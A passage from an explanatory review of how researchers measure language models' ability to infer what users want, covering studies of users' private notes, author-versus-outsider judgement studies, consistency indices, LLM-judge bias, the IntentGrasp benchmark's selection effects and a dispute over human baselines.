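In the second, a user gave their height and weight and asked for a "3 day split", a workout plan spread over three days. The assistant added a nutrition section, cardio advice and a list of tips. The user's next message asked for a five-day diet without lactose or eggs. Gemini guessed that the user was satisfied with the workout and the calorie target, but the user had written "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." The note also described the plan as being for weight loss, a goal the user had never stated but the assistant had correctly inferred from their height and weight.

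### What the notes add

The notes also contained complaints that users never sent. From the same 1,985 conversations, Jin and colleagues collected 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction from the notes and 450 from the messages. They used GPT-5.4 to identify dissatisfaction in both. The figures count only examples suitable for training a model and exclude anything under six words, so they aren't estimates of how often people were unhappy. The box for reactions also asked users where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, which may have prompted complaints they would not otherwise have put into words. Still, a large gap fits the log study by Potts and Sudhof, in which users did not visibly object to most failures.

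To test whether the notes are useful for training, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the replies that users disliked, once following the notes and once following the user's next message. They then trained one copy of a small Qwen3.5 model, with 4 billion parameters, to prefer each set of rewrites. On Arena-Hard, a general test of following instructions, the model trained with the notes won 48.1% of its comparisons after adjusting for style, against 43.6% for the one trained with messages and 22.5% for the untrained model. The version with notes had more than twice as many training examples, so its higher win rate could be due to the number of examples rather than their quality. Arena-Hard also uses other people's requests, so it doesn't test whether the model came to understand the users who wrote the notes.

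In another experiment, the models predicted the user's next message, with and without the notes. A different model scored how well each prediction matched the actual message from 0 to 100, where 25 means minimal overlap and 50 a partial match. The notes raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, from 21.3 to 35.5, while the other two models gained 6 or 7 points.

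This gain is probably larger than the notes would give in general, because the researchers kept only cases in which a model had rated the notes at least 4 out of 5 for how informative they were. Participants could also write notes at any time, even after the ten minutes ended, so someone who wrote a reaction after sending the next message might have revealed what that message was about.

Even with good notes, the predictions remained poor, partly because people don't say everything they think. A user who wanted to learn the piano noted that a reply had too many bullet points, but didn't mention the format in the next message. All three models predicted that message less well with the notes than without them.

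### The missing human score

ThoughtTrace gives no score for people guessing the notes, and its appendix on this test describes only models making the guesses and models marking them. It is therefore unclear whether the average of 2.93 is due to weak models or to a lack of clues in the conversations. If human readers also scored about 2.9, the notes would mostly contain things that nobody could work out from the conversation, as may be true of the motorcycle question. A human score of 4 would mean that the models were missing clues that people can use. Jin and colleagues claim only that the notes are difficult for language models to infer, which their data support. The study does not show that models understand users worse than people do.

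Both ends of the scale are uncertain too. Even the user may not be able to score a perfect 5, because someone who sends a message for three reasons and writes down one might write down another if asked again the next day. A guess that names one of the other two reasons would be correct but score badly.

At the low end of the scale, a stock guess such as "I want more detail" might score well above 1. The users' messages scored 3.22 for how well they covered the reasons, higher than the models' guesses scored for matching those reasons. The two scales measure slightly different things, and some of the markers were different, so the scores can't be compared directly. But a program that simply repeated the user's message might do as well as the models. Scoring such a program would take little work, as would scoring a few hundred guesses by people, since the conversations and notes are public.

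### Authors and readers of the same post

Other studies have compared outside readers' judgments of what a person meant or felt with that person's own account. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people in the United States submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark which of 27 emotions each post expressed, if any. Six other people then labelled each post: three who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

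The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's choices. These are averages over all the emotions:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with the author's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Agreement between the authors and the outsiders, whether people or models, ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models did better than people on every emotion except grief, sadness and curiosity, on which readers with the author's background did as well or better.

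The models' lead came from higher recall. They found more of the author's emotions but weren't right more often when they named one. They also tended to name more emotions than the author did, which may explain part of their lead.

On average, the five models were unanimous about whether a post expressed a given emotion 84% of the time, compared with 70% for the human readers. Unanimity is easier for five voters than for six, and most posts don't express most emotions, so "no" is often an easy answer. Even so, the models resemble the two annotators in the essay example, who agreed with each other far more than with the people they were labelling.

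Readers sometimes had too little information to tell what an author felt. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were Reddit replies, which readers saw without the surrounding discussion. When posts used words that express the feeling, such as "happy" or "thank you", readers and authors agreed almost perfectly.

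Two of the researchers checked the authors' labels and judged that 9.2% could not reasonably fit the post. Li and colleagues kept these labels because outsiders cannot verify what an author felt. Careless answers at that rate would lower the agreement somewhat but are unlikely to explain a kappa below 0.45.

Interpreting a request is like interpreting a post in that a reader infers a private state from someone's text, and the author can correct the reader. But people write posts for an audience and requests to get something done, and a request usually gives more clues to what its author wants than a post about a dove gives to what its author feels. The study is therefore good evidence that readers' labels can differ widely from authors' and that models can match human readers, but its kappa values don't carry over to requests.

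### Guessing a stranger's opinions

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tests a task further removed from user requests. GPT-4 received a profile of a real survey respondent, with details such as education, location and religion, and chose which of two answers that person had given to a question. It was right on 62.3% of 300 questions, compared with 63.3% for the majority of three outside annotators and 50% for guessing. Two annotators agreed with each other on about 60% of the questions, which Dong and colleagues call reasonably consistent, although random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

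GPT-4 and the annotators also rated how certain they were. When highly certain, GPT-4 was right 79.2% of the time and people 71.4%, but each figure comes from fewer than 50 questions, so GPT-4's lead could easily be chance. A larger set of about 3,000 survey questions gives better evidence that GPT-4's certainty is informative. It was right 80% of the time when highly certain and 60% otherwise. The older GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it rated itself as certain.

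These scores transfer poorly to requests because the annotators had only a profile of the respondent, and nothing the respondent had said about the question. As the researchers point out, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like. The result on certainty is more useful, because a model that labels users' intent could flag the cases it is unsure of, and a researcher could leave them out or ask the user about them. The study did not test whether a current model's certainty would be as informative about a request.

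### Searchers who judged their own searches

The studies of emotions and opinions treat the person's own answer as correct by definition, so they can't test whether it is. A study of web search could, because the researchers knew which page of results was better without asking anyone. For *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) had paid assessors pick queries from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons, which produced 23,530 queries. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors. All six saw two pages of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they had typed the query. Nobody told the owners which queries were theirs.

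In five of the six tests, the researchers made one page worse on purpose, on the assumption that Google's own order is better on average than any reshuffled one. The table shows how many judgements they would have needed to establish that the better page was better:

| How the worse page differed | Owners | Other people | Owners clearly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42 to 50 in place of results 12 to 20 | 19 | 24 | Yes |
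| Two results near the top swapped with two lower down | 191 | 322 | Yes |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | No |
| One later result moved up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | No |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | Yes |

Owners chose the better page more often in all five tests, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. The advantage per judgement was small, at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it reduced the number of judgements needed by more than 40% in two of the tests.

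Owners may have done better because they recognised the better page. They had already seen Google's results for their own queries, and in three of the tests the better page was Google's usual first page. Chouldechova and Mease designed the first test to avoid this by using two pages that both differed from the usual one, and owners still did better.

The last row of the table comes closest to showing a misread request. For "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the worse page showed results for the query without "Mastercard". A stranger can see that the results leave out a word, but only the person who wrote the query knows whether that word mattered.

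The sixth test compared two versions of Google's search algorithm that the company was considering. Outsiders disliked the change, owners were neutral about it, and measurements from live traffic were also neutral. Google didn't publish the details, so other researchers can't check the result, but it suggests that outsiders' judgements can sometimes mislead a developer.

Of the three comparisons with outsiders, this one is the most relevant to intent, because each person typed a search query for their own purpose and then judged which response served that purpose. A similar test for assistants would give the requester and several outsiders the same two replies to compare. It would measure whether outsiders can recognise a good reply, but not whether they can name the purpose behind the request.

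An older study by Voorhees, which Chouldechova and Mease cite, found that comparisons of search systems changed little when someone other than the search topic's author judged the results. This seems to contradict Chouldechova and Mease, but both findings can be true, because outsiders' mistakes can shift every system's score without changing the order. Third-party labels, like simulated users, may therefore be good enough for ranking models by how well they read intent, but not for estimating how often any of them reads it correctly. Even the ranking would be wrong if a model made the same mistake as the annotators. In the essay example, a model that always proofread would rank above one that asked what the user wanted checked.

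When the requester isn't available, it matters somewhat who judges the request instead. In another study, by Bailey and colleagues, experts on a topic agreed with its author more than non-experts did. Readers who shared an author's background also did slightly better in the emotion study. An experienced programmer is probably a better judge of what a developer wanted than a crowd worker who doesn't know the code.

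### Where the requester's word falls short

Asking requesters is often impractical. A search company can't trace the people behind the queries in its logs and ask them to judge the results. In the search study, the researchers could use only 39% to 55% of the queries in each test because many assessors hadn't completed their tasks. The requests that participants submit may also differ from their usual ones. Assessors' queries had about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google queries, perhaps because people picked the corrected version. ThoughtTrace participants knew that researchers would read their conversations, so they may have chosen tasks that were easy to explain.

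Users' own accounts of what they meant can also be wrong. One ThoughtTrace user asked for help planning a trip to Paris, including what activities to do. In a private note, the user gave the reason for the message as an interest in the AI's ideas. The assistant sent a five-day itinerary of roughly 1,500 words. The user then wrote "i meant to say what are the top 3 things i should do", and asked for a quicker answer. Neither the first message nor its note mentioned three things or a short reply. Perhaps the user had wanted a short list all along and didn't think to say so. Or perhaps the user wanted one only after seeing the itinerary, and then described that as the original meaning. In that case, a test that marked the assistant wrong for not sending a short list would penalise it for missing a wish the user didn't yet have.

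Because participants could add notes after the reply arrived, some of the reasons in the collection may be explanations they made up afterwards. Each note has a timestamp, so researchers could separate the reasons people wrote before the reply from those they wrote after it, and check whether the early ones are easier or harder to guess.

Writing notes can also change the conversation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer or more extreme preferences, because those are easier to put into words. The researchers told participants they would evaluate the quality of the notes, which could lead someone to supply a reason for a message they had sent without much thought. Measuring this effect would require a second group that did the same tasks without notes. The conversations have a median of eight messages, compared with two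 in WildChat, but the payment and the ten-minute slots could explain the difference as well as the notes could.

People also can't report a requirement that hasn't crossed their mind. Someone who asks an agent to delete old documents probably isn't thinking "but not the only copy of my thesis", and wouldn't write it in a note of a dozen words. Users take limits like this for granted. If researchers graded an agent only against such notes, it would get no credit for protecting the thesis. A careful outsider who asks what would upset the user may identify these requirements better than the user's own account of the request does.

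Sometimes the user's wishes change when the answer arrives. The user who complained in private about unrequested nutrition advice went on to ask for a diet of 2,200 calories a day, the lower end of the range in that advice. Judged by the note, the assistant had made an over-liberal error, but the user's next message built on the advice. The user may have disliked the length of the reply and still found the calorie target useful, and the record does not show whether they would have wanted a diet plan if the assistant had sent only the workout.

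## How can inference be scored when the intent is unknown?

Most tests have no record of what the user wanted, so testers score models against a substitute, and each substitute measures something narrower than understanding the user. For example, a model can answer a question consistently across many wordings and still misread it every time. Scores also depend on which items the testers keep and how they estimate human scores. In IntentGrasp, a large benchmark from 2026, most models did worse than random guessing on the hardest items, but the way the researchers picked those items guaranteed much of that result.

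### Five substitutes

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book me a table for Friday", and nobody records what the user had in mind. A tester could still score the assistant in several ways:

| Substitute for the user's intent | What the tester does here | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement planted by the author | Puts a note on the phone that one guest uses a wheelchair | The assistant thought of what the author thought of |
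| A complete task with a part removed | Deletes "for four people" from a longer request | The assistant found the missing number or asked for it |
| A majority label | Asks outside readers, most of whom expect dinner | The assistant reads the request as most outsiders do |
| An LLM judge | Has a second model decide whether the booking is suitable | Another model finds the booking sensible |
| Consistency across phrasings | Rewords the request as "I need a restaurant table on Friday" | The wording doesn't affect the booking |

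An assistant that booked an accessible restaurant for four at 7 p.m. could pass all five tests even if the user wanted lunch.

Removing part of a complete task comes closest to having a real record of intent, because someone wrote the full version. But the tester decides what to remove. Pu and colleagues chose details partly by how badly the task would fail without them, whereas real users tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A planted requirement gives a clear pass or fail, but the result applies only to users who share the test author's assumptions.

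### Splitting up the variation in a model's answers

Consistency is the only one of the five that can be scored without a right answer. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) reason that a model that understands its users should give similar answers to requests with the same intent and different answers to requests with different intents. They collect many answers and divide the variation among them into variation due to intent, variation due to phrasing, and a residual, which is the variation that remains when the model gets the same prompt again.

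Suppose a tester asks a model how many days lettuce, milk and yogurt last in a shop. The tester puts each question in four wordings and asks each wording twice. With invented answers, the calculation goes like this:

- The answers average 7 days for lettuce, 10 for milk and 13 for yogurt. These averages are 3 below, equal to and 3 above the overall average of 10, so the variance due to intent is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6.
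- For each food, three wordings produce answers 1 day below that food's average, and the fourth produces answers 3 days above it. The variance due to phrasing is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3.
- The two answers to any one wording are 1 day above and 1 day below that wording's average, so the residual variance is 1.

The total is 10, and the intent's share is 6 / 10, or 60%. Phrasing accounts for 30% and the residual for 10%. Kunievsky and Evans also calculate the intent's share of the variation due to the request, which excludes the residual and is 6 / 9, or 67%. Their overall index is the harmonic mean of the two shares, 0.63.

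For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions on each of five topics: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different intents, such as the calories an adult burns in an hour of walking, running or yoga. GPT-4.1 rephrased each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English, and the researchers kept ten very different phrasings. They asked each of five models for 25 answers to every combination of question, intent and phrasing, about 1.8 million answers in all.

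The intent's share was about 20% for the two smallest models, LLaMAs with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and two Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. Size doesn't explain all of this difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the largest LLaMA. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, its answers clustered around 40 under some wordings and were mostly above 100 under others. Phrasing accounted for 69% of the variation on that question.

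Some of the gap between small and large models comes from randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt again, and lowering it reduced the residual, especially for the small models. If the shelf-life model always gave the same answer to the same wording, its residual would be zero and its intent share would rise from 60% to 67%, though it would be no better at inferring intent. Randomness doesn't fully explain the gap, because the small models' average answers also changed little from one intent to another. When the smallest LLaMA estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour, its answers for mornings, evenings and weekends overlapped almost completely.

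The results for phrasing are less stable than those for intent. In two checks of the method, the average intent share of the five models was 39% both times, but the phrasing share was 16% in one and 27% in the other. It isn't clear why.

### Steady but wrong

A model that misread every question in the same way could still score well. Suppose the shelf-life model assumed someone had already opened the food at home, and its answers averaged 2, 5 and 8 days. The averages would be as far apart as before, so the intent share would still be 60%. It would also be 60% if the model mixed up lettuce and yogurt every time. The test does detect a model that treats different requests as the same. If the model averaged 10 days for all three foods, its intent share would be zero.

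Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they measure consistency, not correctness. They give the example of a model trained only on data up to 2020 that is asked about the economy in 2023. Its answers may be wrong but agree with one another, which suggests that it understood the questions but lacked the facts. But a model that had the right facts and misunderstood the questions would get the same score.

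They suggest that researchers with an answer key could mark each answer right or wrong and divide up the variation in the marks instead. This shows whether errors go with particular intents or particular phrasings. It doesn't answer the objection, because the marks don't vary whether a model is always wrong or always right. Researchers would also have to report accuracy, which requires knowing what the user meant.

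The experiment also tested very little unstated intent. Kunievsky and Evans introduce their idea with a traveller who wants the fastest way to Terminal B and might ask "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?" That request doesn't mention speed, so a model has to infer it. But the questions in the experiment name the quantity, the unit and the food or activity, so a model that took every request literally could do very well on them. An assistant that always answered "Where is Lin Wei?" with a location could also do very well, because its answer would change with the person and stay the same across wordings.

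The right target is below 100%. One question asks for the average body mass index of 12 groups, which include "adults" and "middle-aged adults". A well-informed model should give nearly the same figure for both, which lowers its intent share. The shares are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but a 50% share doesn't mean that a model understands half of what people want.

### Judges that misread in the same way

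The consistency test still depends on an LLM judge, because GPT-4.1 decided whether each reworded question had kept its intent. Two people checked 200 of the rewordings. One thought that 95% kept the intent and the other 91%, but both rejected only three of the 25 rewordings that at least one of them rejected. Their kappa was 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans attribute this to how rare rejections were, which does lower kappa. But we still can't tell which rewordings changed the meaning, so some of the variation due to phrasing may be a correct response to a real difference. Kunievsky and Evans point out that all five models got the same rewordings, so the comparison between them should hold. However, the test would penalize a model more if it noticed small differences in meaning.

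A judge does more damage when it has to guess the user's intent and guesses as the tested model does. Take 100 ambiguous requests, each with two possible meanings. Model A understands 60 of them and Model B understands 80. The judge understands 60 and passes any answer that fits its own reading. If it misreads exactly the same requests as Model A, it passes all of Model A's answers. If its mistakes are unrelated to Model B's, it passes Model B when both are right (48 requests) or both are wrong (8). These are invented numbers:

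| | Requests understood | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 100% |
| Model B | 80% | 56% |

The example is extreme, because two models rarely make identical mistakes unless they are copies of each other. But smaller overlaps in mistakes would still favour models that resemble the judge. There seems to be little direct evidence of the size of this effect in tests of intent.

The risk is much lower when the judge gets the intent in writing and only has to compare it with the answer. For example, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave their judge a list of conditions, and Jin and colleagues gave theirs the user's private note. The judge can still make mistakes in the comparison.

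Zhang and colleagues used two judges from different companies for their log study, but this doesn't remove errors that both judges make, and models trained on much the same text may share many. ThoughtTrace could be used to measure a judge's errors directly. The judge would score the same guesses with and without the user's note, and comparing the scores would show how often it accepted a wrong guess when it didn't have the note.

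### IntentGrasp and its hardest items

Majority labels and other annotations are plentiful. For *IntentGrasp*, Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) combined 49 existing datasets from 12 areas, including banking queries, maths tutoring, toxic speech, and the reasons scientists cite each other's papers. They rewrote about 2,000 terse labels as full statements. For example, "uses" became a statement that the writer is using data or methods from the cited paper. Each item is a multiple-choice question with up to ten options, and the wrong options are other labels from the same dataset.

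The benchmark has a main test, the All Set, with 12,909 items, and a harder selection of 470 called the Gem Set. Yin and colleagues tested 11 open models and nine commercial ones. These are average F1 scores for some of them:

| | All Set | Gem Set |
|---|---|---|
| People (estimated) | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 24.7% |
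| GPT-5.4 | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 49.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 43.9% | 4.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, all 20 models scored below 60% on the All Set and below 25% on the Gem Set, where 17 of them did worse than random guessing (15.2%). To save money, the researchers tested the commercial models on three samples of 470 items from the All Set instead of all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged just under 60%, but scored above 60% on two of the three samples.

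The Gem Set scores need much more careful interpretation. Yin and colleagues built the set from All Set items that all 11 open models had got wrong on their first run, then balanced the areas. Those models were bound to do badly on it. All 11 scored below the 15.2% expected from guessing, compared with only six of the nine commercial models, which played no part in the selection.

The open models had missed some of the selected items through bad luck. Llama 3.3 scored 0% on the Gem Set with the options in their original order. When the researchers changed only the order of the options, it scored between 5% and 6% on all three attempts.

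The commercial models' low scores could mean that the items are hard, but selection and wrong labels can also produce low scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with ten options each, and 50 of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Good models choose the sensible answer to those 50 and are marked wrong. A filter that keeps only questions all the models "failed" might keep 40 of the mislabelled questions and 60 of the other 950, raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 40%. A reader who understood every question perfectly would then score 60%. A new model that got six of the 60 sound questions right and chose the sensible answer to the other 40 would score 6%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

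Models can score below chance even when all the labels are correct. Random guessing scores 10% because a guesser has no preference among the options. If every question in a set has one tempting wrong answer, similar models will all tend to choose it and score below 10%.

Many of the Gem Set's labels are open to dispute, though the number that are wrong is unknown. Annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 to 0.76 on three of its larger sources, which together supply 130 items. A filter based on failure is most likely to keep the disputed items. The wrong options come at random from the same dataset's labels, so a second option may also fit. Somebody could read all 470 items in a few days and count the doubtful ones.

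Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also filtered their phone scenarios by difficulty, but they kept only those that at least one model passed. An item that is hard for one group may be easy for another. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. A test made only of those 43 would make people look very bad at the task, as the Gem Set does with models.

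### Where the 81.1% comes from

Yin and colleagues calculated IntentGrasp's human score by averaging the human scores or agreement rates reported for its source datasets, weighted by the number of items. No one took either IntentGrasp test to produce it. Only 20 of the 49 datasets had a reported figure, and they hold 5,125 of the All Set's items, so the 81.1% human score leaves out the other 7,784.

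The 20 figures also measure different things. Some are percentages of agreement and others are kappas, with a kappa of 0.755 treated as a score of 75.5%. A dataset of empathetic replies, which supplies 50 of the Gem Set's items, counts as 100% because one expert labelled it by hand and there was no second annotator to compare with. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not a perfect substitute for testing people.

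The same method estimates the human score on the Gem Set at 83.3%, higher than on the All Set, although the Gem Set is meant to be harder. The estimate depends on which datasets the items come from, not on which items were chosen. People might find the 470 items easy, or nearly as confusing as the models did.

The All Set does not have the selection problem, and the gap there between about 60% and about 80% may be partly real. But part of it probably comes from each dataset's labelling conventions, which the original annotators had learned and the models had not. Yin and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on the benchmark's training data, and its All Set score rose from 38.1% to 70.5%, above every commercial model. Its score on the empathetic replies rose from 18.5% to 68.8%. When they trained it on the other 11 areas without the empathetic replies, its score on those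 replies rose by one point.

They repeated this for each area and see the results as strong evidence that the training carries over. Without training on the area being tested, the model gained 24 points on general queries and 15 on questions about the coronavirus, but less than five in eight of the 12 areas. A model that had become much better at working out what people want should have improved substantially in more areas.

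### A dispute over how well people do

Measuring people directly doesn't settle how to score inference. In 2024, Dentella, Günther and colleagues reported that models did worse than people on questions about short, simple statements. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses both of them. The question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?", and the answer in the key is no.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, argue that this study overstated how well people do and understated how well models do. They gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the statements and the question together and got 85.2% right. The other half saw the question only after the statements disappeared and got 73.0% right. The original study reported 90%, a figure that included two very easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red.

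In an earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 81% and Falcon, an open model with 180 billion parameters, scored 76%. Both did better than people who couldn't reread the text, but neither did better than people who could. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the comparison with people who couldn't reread, because people usually hear or read something only once. But the models had the whole text available when they answered, so only the people had to rely on memory. Someone standing in for a chat assistant could reread the user's message, so for that purpose it is fairer to compare models with people who could reread. Those people still beat every model in the original study, though by a smaller margin. When Rakshit and colleagues tested the newer models o1-mini and GPT-5 in December 2025,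 both beat people who could reread.

Rakshit and colleagues' complaint about the marking is stronger. They asked 350 people to judge 840 longer answers that the original study had also collected from models, with at least five people for each question, and counted a verdict only if 80% agreed. These judges accepted 191 answers that the study had marked wrong and rejected 54 that it had marked right. One of the answers marked wrong was "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context", although the statements did include Molly laughing at Andrew and the expected answer was yes. The judges didn't reach 80% agreement either way on nearly two in five of the answers, so there may be no agreed mark for those.

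The questions reward literal reading. Two in five are about actions that people usually do to each other, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. People and the weakest models made more mistakes on these. Someone who assumes that Mary was kissed back is filling in an unstated detail, which counts as understanding in the tests of hints.

Dentella and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the 2026 paper. In a related dispute over judgments of grammar, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that applying different standards to people and models makes the models look better than they are. The same objection would apply to a test in which only the people can no longer see the text, but it doesn't affect the marking errors or the results for GPT-5. Leivada (2025), one of the original study's authors, concluded from that study that reasoning cannot emerge from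 statistical inference. One kind of puzzle was always weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and newer models no longer show the gap.

### What a sound test would record

For the Friday table, a sound test would first have the user write down what they want before the assistant replies, in this case lunch for four near the office. An outside reader would separately list limits the user may take for granted, such as a maximum price or wheelchair access for a guest, and the user would confirm or cross out each one. If the user changed their mind after seeing the reply, the testers would record the new wish separately.

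A group of people would then get the same message, information and instructions as the model and guess what the user wanted. Their score would be a human baseline for these items. If nearly all of them guessed dinner, a model that guessed dinner would have done as well as could be expected, and a model that asked would have done better.

The test would include some requests that mean only what they say. Several users with the same goal would each write their own request, which would vary the phrasing more naturally than translation does. The researchers would report accuracy next to consistency. Any LLM judge would mark answers against the written intent, and the user would check a sample of the judge's marks.

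To build a harder set, the researchers could use one group of models to find difficult items and a different group to measure performance on them. Before that measurement, the users could check those items again, because if every model misread a request, its recorded intent may be wrong.
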